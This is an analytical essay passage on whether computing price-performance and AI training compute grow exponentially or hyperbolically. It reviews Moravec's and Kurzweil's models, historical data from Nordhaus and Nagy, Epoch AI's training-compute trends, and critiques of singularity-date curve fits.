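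*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) links knowledge (W) and speed (V) differently. Moravec, a roboticist, assumed that the gains from innovations multiply. A better sorting method may halve the computation a job needs, and a better circuit may double the number of gates in a given space, for a combined factor of four. Each addition to W then multiplies V, so V = exp(W). If humans alone add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers alone add to W, so that dW/dt = V, the solution is V = −1/t, with a pole at t = 0.

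His most realistic case combines the two, with dW/dt = 1 + V, and gives

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

This curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential until shortly before the pole. Suppose human engineers alone would double V every two years. Thirteen years before the pole, computers contribute 1 per cent as much as the engineers, and V grows at 35.0 per cent a year instead of 34.7. No record of computer prices is precise enough to show this difference, so a long, steady exponential is weak evidence against this kind of feedback.

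The table keeps the rule dW/dt = V and changes only the link between knowledge and speed. B is the scale effect for V.

| Assumed link | Resulting rule for V | B | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = W | dV/dt = V | 0 | exponential |
| V = W·log W | dV/dt ≈ V·log V | none fixed | double exponential |
| V = W² | dV/dt = 2·V^1.5 | 1/2 | hyperbola |
| V = W^m, with m above 1 | dV/dt = m·V^(2−1/m) | 1 − 1/m | hyperbola |
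| V = exp(√W) | dV/dt = V²/(2·log V) | none fixed | superexponential, with a pole |
| V = exp(W) | dV/dt = V² | 1 | hyperbola |

Moravec thought V = exp(W) was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock takes more computing to search. He tried exp(√W) and still weaker links, but the pole remained until he reached V = W. He couldn't solve the cases between W and W², and guessed that growth there might be uncomputably fast without quite reaching a pole. But V = W·log W, which is between the two, gives an ordinary double exponential.

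Kurzweil agreed that innovations usually multiply, and called his own V = c₁·W conservative. He also worked out the multiplicative case and found the pole, but set that case aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world and because the data matched a double exponential. The first reason applies to any hyperbola and doesn't make it a worse description of the past. He then suggested that knowledge might behave like a network of n users, whose total value he estimated as n·log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which would restore the pole.

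Nobody has measured W, and renaming exp(W) "knowledge" would not change any prediction. But researchers can test whether a given amount of computing improves V by a fixed amount, as in Kurzweil's first model, or by a fixed percentage, as in Moravec's. In the knowledge production function, with computing as the only research effort and λ = 1, these correspond to β = 1 and β = 0. The estimate of β for chip density, about 0.2, is closer to Moravec's assumption, but this is only weak evidence because the estimate is based on human research effort, and nobody knows how well computing substitutes for engineers.

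### Forty-nine machines and one formula

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale the points curved upwards. By his reading, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. He summarised the curve as

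S = 10^(6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year−1900)/100) − 11.00)

where S is calculations per second for $1,000 in constant dollars. The formula gives 10^−5 for 1900, roughly 1 for 1950 and 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000. Its doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, a fall of 1.2 per cent every year.

The formula has the same shape as the model with growing resources, which gives c₄ = log(3.4)/100, or 1.2 per cent a year. Spending on computing should therefore have grown only 3.4-fold over the century. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, so his equations would imply around $300 billion in 1905. But *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that manufacturers had made only about 130,000 calculating machines in total up to 1910. The curve may still fit, but with these numbers the mechanism behind it doesn't match the historical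 evidence on spending. Giving extra resources steeply diminishing returns would fix the mismatch, but would add another parameter chosen to produce the right answer.

### Six series of records

Nagy and colleagues tested the competing curves statistically, using a database that the engineers Koh and Magee published in 2006. The database covers three tasks, each measured both in physical terms and per dollar.

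| Task | Performance | Performance for money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | information per unit volume | information per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
| Transport | kilobits per second | kilobits per second, per kilometre and per dollar | single, coaxial and optical cable |
| Transformation | million instructions per second | million instructions per second per dollar | mechanical calculators to integrated circuits |

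Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only record values, the items that no earlier item had beaten. Such a frontier series suits an incomplete database because it requires only the best machine of each period.

Koh and Magee had drawn straight lines through the logarithms. Their method assumes that growth is exponential and that each point's error is independent of the others, and the leftover errors contradicted both assumptions. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted

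log y(t) = (1/λ)·log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

which is the Box-Cox trend with an error term ε, exponential at λ = 0 and hyperbolic below it. They let the errors at two dates t and t′ have covariance σ²·exp(−|t − t′|/ρ), where σ² is the variance and ρ sets how quickly the link fades. If one tape drive is well above the trend, another from two years later probably is too, and counting them as two independent pieces of evidence would make the fit look more certain than it is.

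The estimate of λ was significantly below zero in all six series. The doubling time changes by 0.693·λ years per year, so a λ of −0.1, for example, shortens it by about three and a half years over half a century. The pole falls in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β. Nagy and colleagues calculated a date and a standard error for each pole and concluded that the errors were much too large for the dates to be meaningful.

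They then tried two other curves. One was a double exponential of the same form as Kurzweil's formula. The other consisted of two exponentials that meet at a break, with the data choosing the date of the break. To compare them they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of parameters)·log(number of points) − 2·log(likelihood)

A lower score is better, and the first term penalises flexible curves. The two-piece exponential has one more parameter than the hyperbola but scored better in five of the six series, all except bandwidth in kilobits per second. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. All these differences were too small to establish a ranking.

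The rejection of a constant growth rate is therefore the firmest result, though its rejection in all six series is weaker evidence than it appears. Speed and speed per dollar come largely from the same machines, so the series are not six independent tests. The standard likelihood-ratio test also tends to exaggerate the evidence for a break when the break's date is estimated from the data, because a curve without a break has no such date to estimate. And if engineers built many more kinds of machine in later decades, progress at the frontier could have accelerated slightly even if progress in typical machines did not, because the record-holder came from a larger field. Nagy and colleagues warn that fits to past data are unreliable guides, and that allowing two trends leaves no reason to rule out a third.

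Even a perfect hyperbola would not prove that information had compounded. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive the same equation from a rather artificial model in which knowledge does not feed back into its own growth. They suppose that an innovation needs many parts, that engineers finish the parts at independent random times, and that the innovation arrives when the last part is finished. If there is a latest possible finishing date, and unit cost falls in a certain way as the probability of having finished rises, performance follows a hyperbola with its pole at that date.

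According to Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the cost of a gigabyte on a hard drive had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat, whereas a hyperbola fitted to data up to 2011 would have predicted that they would fall faster than ever. Because a flood caused the break, it is weak evidence about how ideas accumulate. Rieber and Muehlhauser also extended Koh and Magee's figures for computing speed per dollar with newer machines and found that it was still growing exponentially.

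### A break near 1944

Nordhaus, an economist, traced computing power back to hand calculation. His unit is the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He compared the earliest machines by how fast they added, later ones by formulas that also include memory and word length, and modern ones by their performance on standard sets of programs. To check whether linking these measures into one index had distorted it, he had a 1.7 GHz personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test, compared with 410 billion times according to the index.

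Between 1850 and 2006, the real cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, nearly all of it after the Second World War. The most likely date for a single break in the trend is 1944, though the data can't clearly distinguish it from the years on either side. Nordhaus also estimated a separate rate for each decade after 1945. The table gives his rates as doubling times, next to those from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

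| Period | Fall in cost (% a year, logarithmic) | Doubling time (years) | Formula's doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | about 115 | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–55 | 45.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | 36.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | 21.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | 74.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Progress jumped in the 1940s, slowed for three decades and jumped again around 1985, and a smooth curve misses most of these changes. Only the two jumps are statistically clear, and Nordhaus left the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s unexplained. Nagy and colleagues decline to interpret the breaks in their fits as technological revolutions, whereas Nordhaus treats the break in his as a real event.

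In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray divided the history of computing performance per dollar into three periods of exponential growth. By his figures, it doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

The accounts differ most over the years before 1945. Between 1900 and 1945, price-performance rises about 25,000-fold in Kurzweil's formula, about 90-fold at Gray's rate, and only fourfold at 3 per cent a year, the higher of Nordhaus's two early rates. Part of the gap arises because Nordhaus includes running costs, which matter a great deal for a machine that needs a clerk to operate it, while Kurzweil counts speed per dollar spent on the machine. A list of famous machines also favours unusual ones. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered price and performance figures reasonably reliable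 for only 12. Some estimates of a machine's performance differ by a factor of three.

A double exponential fits only if price-performance was growing slowly but at an already rising rate in those early decades. If price-performance was almost flat, the record looks more like a break in the trend. Researchers often assume a constant rate instead. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites both Koh and Magee and Nordhaus in support of steady exponential improvement, although Nordhaus found the largest break in the whole record.

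### The formula's forecast for 2023

For 2023, Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of 0.91 years and 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000, which is about his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. The AMD RX 7600, a graphics card on sale that year at a list price of $270, does 21.5 trillion 32-bit (single-precision) operations per second, or 8 × 10^13 for $1,000. The formula reaches that level in 2016.

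AI chips do more operations per second because they use numbers with fewer bits. The prices and speeds in the table come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an online post that defends the accelerating curve, and from the discussion below it.

| Hardware | Precision | Trillion operations a second | Price | Operations a second for $1,000 | Formula is higher by a factor of |
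|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | 21.5 | $270 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 3,958 | $30,603 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 83 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 661 | $1,600 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 |

Real programs seldom reach these peak speeds, and the cards need a computer around them, so the actual gaps are larger. Inflation makes them smaller. Prices in the United States rose by about three-quarters between 2000 and 2023, so if Kurzweil's constant dollars are those of about 2000, correcting for inflation would shrink each gap by a little under half. Even in the comparison most favorable to the formula, it would then be too high by a factor of about 15.

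Kurzweil notes in his essay that his values from 2000 onwards assume a simpler kind of calculation, the sort an artificial neural network performs at each connection, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. But he fitted his formula to ordinary twentieth-century machines, and it has no hundredfold jump at 2000, so this assumption is a poor explanation for the RX 7600's shortfall, even though the factor could account for all of it. The 8-bit rows, which measure short-number arithmetic for neural networks, also fall short.

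*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart and judges it to be on trend, but large deviations are hard to see on a chart that covers a century. The investor Steve Jurvetson published an extended version of the chart in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024). It spans an improvement of 10^21, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up about a tenth of its height. Jurvetson reads it as a straight line, which would mean an average doubling time of 1.8 years throughout. One of its points is a forecast for 2026. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* argues that errors of three orders of magnitude hardly matter on such charts, but that noise that large could hide half an order of magnitude of progress over the last few years.

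Improvement has also been slower than the formula requires. The research organisation Epoch AI finds in *Trends in AI* that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. That is a 3.3-fold gain over three years, compared with the formula's tenfold gain between 2023 and 2026.

### Whether the slowdown is one hardware generation

Defenders of the accelerating curve usually argue that a few recent years show only one hardware generation. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off, and Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over each time. He counted five such technologies by 2001, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits would follow. Measuring only the flattening part of the latest S-curve would therefore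 underestimate the long-run trend.

In Nordhaus's figures, computing performance per dollar doubled every 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, then every 0.9 years for the next decade. A forecaster who extended the recent trend in 1985 would have badly underestimated the progress that followed. Estimates from short periods are also noisy. When Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 computers over 11 months, one showed performance per dollar improving by 38 per cent a year and the other by 24 per cent.

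*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* goes further and claims that ten-year exponential forecasts made at any point in the past century would have been consistently too low. Nordhaus's data by decade don't support this. The rate of improvement rose at two of the six boundaries between his periods and fell at the other four, though the falls were mostly too small to be statistically clear.

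The slowdown has also lasted longer than one generation of chips. A former chip designer who replied to the post used a public list to find the best price-performance at each date and noted how long each hundredfold improvement took.

| Period | Observed improvement | Improvement in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 100-fold | 31-fold |
| 2003–2012 | 100-fold | 290-fold |
| 2012–2023 | 100-fold | 2,500-fold |

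Computing was ahead of the formula in the first period and then fell steadily behind it. The list mixes clusters of ordinary computers with graphics cards, so the exact numbers are doubtful. However, the twenty years of slowing include the change from one kind of hardware to the other. General-purpose processors have slowed too. Hampton (2023), in *Twenty first century progress in computing*, describes a continuation of Nordhaus's work that matches standard test scores for these processors to prices collected from the web. The working paper, Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s. The abstract of the journal version, Coyle and Hampton's *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates it to 2010. Both versions describe the cost of computation as still falling rapidly.

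Prices could fall without better chips. Another reply to the post cited reports that Nvidia kept 80 to 90 per cent of the price of its scarce H100 as profit, so competition might cut the price to a fifth or a tenth. Critics answered that the reported margin left out the cost of research and perhaps testing. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023. Giving up margins would also lower prices only once. Price-performance would have to rise 35,000-fold in seven years, doubling every five to six months, to get from the level of the RX 7600 back to Kurzweil's curve by 2030.

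If nothing like that happens, data up to the early 2030s should show whether the formula is right. It predicts a 3,300-fold improvement between 2023 and 2033, against about 54-fold if the rate since 2023 continues. The data series would need to count the price of a complete system and hold the task and the numerical precision constant, because a switch from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers can otherwise look like a jump in progress. For determining whether past progress followed a smooth curve or had a break, purchase prices, running costs and tested speeds for a few dozen more calculating machines from before 1945 would be more useful than data on thousands of modern chips.

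Neither record would be enough to distinguish Kurzweil's mechanism from Moravec's. That would also require knowing how many people worked on each generation of machines, how much of the design work computers did, and whether progress sped up when that share rose.

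## The compute used to train AI models

Training compute depends on both developers' budgets and the price of computation. The largest known training run of 2025 used about a billion times as many operations as training AlexNet, the image classifier that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012. Even a weak scale effect should be visible over a range that wide.

### Counting the operations in a training run

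Few developers publish the number of operations in a run, so researchers reconstruct it. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described two ways of doing so in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). One is to count the arithmetic in the model itself:

operations = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of passes through the data

The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiply-add is two operations. It multiplies by 3 because each example goes forward through the network and then backward to work out the corrections, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image in the forward pass and made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, so its training took just under 5 × 10^17 operations.

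The other way is to start from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of the peak achieved

AlexNet's developers used two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, for five to six days. If the cards ran at a third of their peak, they performed 5.0 × 10^17 operations in total. The two methods rarely agree this well. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, or within a factor of ten for models from before 2012. Errors of this size have little effect on a long trend. For example, doubling the estimate at one end of a billionfold range changes the average growth rate by about 3 per cent.

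Estimates of training compute can depend heavily on what is counted. In OpenAI's analysis, the largest training run was that of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, which used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet. A later table from Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 operations, less than a two-hundredth of OpenAI's figure. The estimates probably differ because most of the program's computing went into simulated games that produced its training data, and those games can be counted as training or left out.

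The usual series also covers only the final training run. Developers train many trial versions first, and papers often don't report them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for less than half of what companies spend on compute for research and development.

### Which models belong in the series

Models published at the same time are trained with very different amounts of compute. In Epoch AI's table, the notable models of 2025 range from about 10^22 operations for a weather model to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A trend fitted to all notable models describes the typical one, while a frontier series includes only those trained with the most compute.

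*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) collected 123 "milestone" systems. Each had to advance the state of the art and meet a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being used in a widely known product. Citations take years to build up, so the choice of models from 2020 onwards was partly subjective. The choice of which systems counted as unusually large was also partly subjective, because Sevilla and colleagues marked them by eye on a chart and then picked a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection.

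Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán used a simpler rule in a 2024 report for Epoch AI, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest when it came out. On the same data from 2010 to May 2024, frontier compute grew 3.7× a year by the old definition and 5.3× by the new one. Varying the cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 made much less difference, giving growth of between 5.15× and 5.44× a year.

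Whichever definition is used, the data lack figures that companies keep secret. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* covers more than 3,000 models, but its trend for notable models since 2010 uses only 428, because the rest fail the notability test or lack a date or a compute estimate. Its table of those models ends in September 2025 and has no entry for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The table also has no figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the three models that led the capability ranking in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in September 2026. In July 2026, the largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI was still that of the year-old Grok 4.

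These gaps aren't random. All seven models in the table after Grok 4 are at least 30 times smaller than it, and most come from developers who publish their models' weights and describe how they trained them. Taken at face value, the table would show training compute collapsing in the second half of 2025. At 5× a year, the trend implies a run of about 4 × 10^27 operations by October 2026, which would be physically possible. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so Colossus 2 would need roughly three months for the run at a third of its peak speed. It is not publicly known whether any company has done such a run.

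### Three estimates of the trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. An addendum extended the data back to a 1959 perceptron (a very simple neural network) and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. Within weeks of the 2018 analysis, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable. He was right that it could not last. If it had, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 35,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

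This estimate depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's lower figure for that model, the largest listed training run up to May 2018 is an image model with 8.7 × 10^21 operations. Compute would then have doubled about every 4.7 months from AlexNet onwards, which is still fast but not far from the later growth rate.

Sevilla and colleagues had many more models and split them into three groups:

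| Group | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010–2022, regular size | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, very large | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The slower growth of the very large models was probably noise, as researchers thought it might be. If that trend had continued from early 2022, large training runs would have reached about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in July 2025, but GPT-4 had already exceeded that in March 2023.

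Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4× to 6×. This means that compute has doubled every 5.2 months, and the total increase among the five largest models at each date is about 10,000-fold. The estimate agrees well with the six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary milestone models, but not with either of the two estimates for the very largest models. Those two estimates came from a handful of record-setting models over six or seven years, so a single unusual program could change the fitted trend.

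Fast growth in one field can also reflect a late start. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, nearly twice as fast as that of frontier models in general. But language models started small, and once the largest of them caught up with the rest of AI around mid-2020, their growth slowed to about 5× a year.

### Testing for a change in the growth rate

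Sevilla and Roldán tested a plain exponential against three alternatives: an exponential whose slope changes at some date, one that can also jump at that date, and a hyperbola. They compared the curves by BIC, the score that Nagy and colleagues used for computing speed. The table gives each alternative's BIC minus that of the plain exponential, so a negative number means the alternative did better.

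| Series | Change of slope | Change with a jump | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010–2024 | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 |
| Ten largest at release | −37.9 | −44.2 | +36.7 |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | +10.5 | +12.1 | +10.5 |
| Ten largest language models at release | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 |

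For notable models, no alternative fits robustly better than the exponential. Sevilla and Roldán resampled the data 1,000 times to test how stable the ranking of the curves was, and the hyperbola beat the exponential in 24 per cent of the samples. The curves with a break beat it in 42 and 46 per cent, but the date of the break could be almost anywhere between 2013 and 2023, which suggests that there was no real break. When they fitted the curves to nine-tenths of the data and predicted the rest, the hyperbola had a slightly smaller error than the exponential (3.24 against 3.27). They concluded that they could not rule out an acceleration.

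The evidence for a change in growth rate is clearer at the frontier. A growth model with a break scores better than one without in every resample, and the break is a slowdown. Growth among the ten largest models fell to about 4.2× a year after 2018, although the date and the new rate depend on whether the analysis includes the AlphaGo programs and allows for a jump. Sevilla and Roldán tentatively suggest that developers could use existing computers to scale up to about 10^22 operations, but had to build large dedicated clusters to go further.

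The hyperbola's score on the frontier data looks worse than it should. A hyperbola with B close to zero is almost an exponential, so its score should be worse than the exponential's by at most the penalty for one extra parameter, which is four or five points in a series of this size. It was 37 points worse, probably because the fitting procedure could not reach such values of B. A better procedure would bring the hyperbola's score close to the exponential's but would not make it better, because a positive B bends the curve upwards and the frontier data bend slightly downwards.

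The exponential also fits later data reasonably well. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth at the 4× to 5× a year that Sevilla and Roldán recommended would reach between 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 operations by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month and more than a year after their report, used about 5 × 10^26. A forecaster in 2020 would have been much less certain, because the data up to then gave growth rates of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models.

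### How large the scale effect could be

If the growth rate is s·y^B, then multiplying y by 10^9 multiplies the growth rate by 10^(9B). AlexNet and Grok 4 are nine orders of magnitude apart. If the growth rate rose by no more than 25 per cent in between, then

10^(9B) ≤ 1.25, so B ≤ log₁₀(1.25)/9 ≈ 0.01

The compute used in the largest training runs grew 5.8× a year from AlexNet to GPT-3 and 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a drop of about 17 per cent in the continuous growth rate. Sevilla and Roldán's frontier estimates imply a drop of about a quarter. The best estimate of B is therefore slightly negative, and 0.01 is a generous upper limit.

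These growth rates are averages over several years, and the midpoints of the two periods are only about 4.5 orders of magnitude apart, so a 25 per cent rise in the growth rate between them would loosen the limit on B to 0.02. The figures for notable models that most favour acceleration, 3.2× a year up to June 2020 and 5.6× a year after December 2018, would give a B of about 0.04.

These values are all far from the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for world output. With that exponent, the growth rate of training compute would have risen about 90,000-fold as compute grew by nine orders of magnitude. A hyperbola with B = 0.55 that grew 5× a year at the time of AlexNet would have reached infinity before the end of 2013.

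The trend looks different if the data start in the 1950s. Training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and about every 5.6 months afterwards, so its growth rate rose 3.8-fold. A forecaster could read this as smooth acceleration. The typical model after 2010 used about 9.5 orders of magnitude more compute than the typical model before, so B would be log₁₀(3.8)/9.5, or about 0.06.

But if this reading were right and B were 0.06, the growth rate should have risen another three and a half times between AlexNet and Grok 4. Instead, it fell. So the change around 2010 was a one-off shift to a steeper exponential, much like the break Nordhaus found in computing costs around 1944. Sevilla and colleagues saw a jump in the slope at that point but not in the level, and their estimates barely changed whether they started the new period in 2010 or 2012. The early part of the series has only 19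 models over 58 years, but the conclusion depends mainly on the later part.

Growth in training compute therefore does not speed up as training runs get larger. Developers who had reached 10^25 operations did not scale up any faster than those who had reached 10^18. The bound still allows a pole in the distant future. Even a B of 0.01 produces one about 60 years away at the present growth rate, but training runs would exhaust any conceivable supply of chips long before then.

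As with chip density, a B of zero could reflect either a feedback loop of constant strength or an outside push that grows steadily. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the compute consists of.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three factors and fitted an exponential to each. The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the resampled estimates.

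| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 2.0 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 1.3 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 1.6 |

These multiply to 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI found for training compute directly in the same analysis. Most of the gap exists because each figure is missing for a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. The share of time that chips spent doing useful work may also have grown, perhaps by 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had data on this.

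Using more chips accounts for about two-fifths of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for a little over a quarter. These shares use a logarithmic scale, where the factors' contributions add up.

The number of chips depends almost directly on spending, since it equals the hardware budget divided by the price of a chip. The length of a training run also depends largely on budget, because running a cluster for twice as long costs about twice as much in chip time, though a longer run also delays the product. Chip speed depends mostly on what engineers know, but faster chips also cost more, and some of the gain in speed comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

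This also helps to explain the break around 2010. In the decades before, training compute doubled every 21 months, close to the two-year doubling time that faster chips alone would give. The steeper trend began when researchers learned to use graphics chips and then to spread one training run over many of them, and when companies became willing to pay for it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis also attributed most of the increase to parallel chips and larger budgets. Learning to train on thousands of chips at once was an advance in knowledge that made larger budgets useful, but it did not supply the money.

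There might still be a financial feedback loop, in which a larger model earns more and its developer can then afford to train an even larger one. The strength of this loop depends on customers and investors, so it could weaken without any change in the technology. Data on training compute over time cannot show how strong the loop is.

### Why single runs cannot keep growing 5× a year

The three factors also have limits, and the limit on training time is the easiest to see. If training runs keep getting 1.53× longer each year, they would go from three months to a year in a little over three years. A run that lasts several years finishes with outdated chips and methods.

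A training run also can't use more chips than exist. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100, but has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, though the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, and Epoch AI reports that the stock's computing power rose 2.6× in a year.

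If the compute used for frontier training runs grows 5× a year while the world's computing capacity grows 2.5×, the share of a year's output that a run uses doubles each year. Longer training explains a factor of about 1.5 of that doubling, and the remaining factor of about 1.3 has to come from giving runs a larger fraction of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes the same point with somewhat older figures. The fraction of chips used by one run cannot exceed one, so frontier runs cannot outgrow the world's capacity indefinitely.

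The limit is not very close, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At a third of their peak speed, these could do about 1.6 × 10^29 operations a year, and training Grok 4 took about 0.3 per cent of that. If that share doubles every year, a single training run would need all of the world's capacity in a little over eight years. The practical limit would come sooner, since several companies own the chips and need many of them to serve customers. A developer that could devote a twentieth of the world's capacity to one run would reach its limit in about four years.

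After that, single training runs could grow only as fast as the total, which at the current rate means doubling every nine months instead of every five. Growth in training compute would slow even if AI research were going better than ever, so a slowdown would be weak evidence that knowledge had stopped accumulating.

### Curves fitted to counts of systems and papers

If growth has to slow at some point, an S-curve is the natural alternative to an exponential. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, describe the history of AI as three S-curves added together:

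L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave i, aᵢ is the ceiling, mᵢ is the midpoint, when growth is fastest, and wᵢ sets how long the wave lasts. They fitted this growth model mainly to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems, with 60 observations between 1950 and 2023, and did not fit it to compute. They concluded from the fit that the current wave would peak around 2024 and fade between 2035 and 2040 without a theoretical breakthrough, and that a technological singularity was therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future.

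The fit has an R² of 0.9996, but such a close fit is easy to achieve with a cumulative count. Each value includes all the earlier ones, so the series can only rise, and its 60 points carry much less information than 60 independent observations. Even the plain exponential, which Jin and colleagues reject, has an R² of 0.945. They also fitted the model to all the data and kept none back to test it.

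Jin and colleagues' own comparison table provides a stronger objection. They ranked the curves by AIC, which is related to BIC but adds only two points for each parameter. The three S-curves scored 168.55. A log-periodic power law, which physicists have used to model financial bubbles, scored almost the same, 168.88. This curve combines oscillations with a power of the time left until a critical date, so it is built around the kind of singularity that Jin and colleagues argue against. BIC would add about four points for each parameter instead of two. The S-curves have nine parameters for their three waves and the power law usually has seven, so under BIC the power law would rank ahead by about four points.

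The curves fitted to parts of the data also contradict the curve fitted to the total. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, industry and collaborations between them. The latest waves have their midpoints at 2017.6, 2022.8 and 2021.7 respectively. After 2022.8 all three curves are slowing down, so their sum must be too, but the curve fitted to the total does not start slowing until its midpoint at 2024.5. The three ceilings add up to about 1,190 systems, against 1,665 for the total, and systems outside the three categories would have to make up the difference.

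This is what one would expect from overfitting. The data stop before the supposed midpoint, and the lower half of an S-curve contains little information about its ceiling. Jin and colleagues checked their result against the number of AI papers on arXiv and got a midpoint near 2025, but that check used 16 observations of another cumulative count.

A hyperbola can mislead in the same way. In February 2026, Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted

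y = k/(t_s − t) + c

to five measures of AI progress and announced a date in 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The essay is partly a joke, but it is open about its method. The five measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of arXiv papers about "emergent" behaviour. When Pedersen fitted all five with a common pole, the best date was always as late as the search allowed. He then looked at each measure separately, and only the count of papers had a best fit at a finite date. The whole forecast rests on that one series.

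The result is quite likely an accident, because the series was chosen as the only one with a pole, and noise alone can bend one curve in five. The series for code had only two observations, which a hyperbola of this kind can always fit perfectly. Three of the exam scores were wrong, but correcting them left the date unchanged to the millisecond because they had never influenced it. Pedersen interprets the result as a measure of human excitement about AI rather than of what AI can do.

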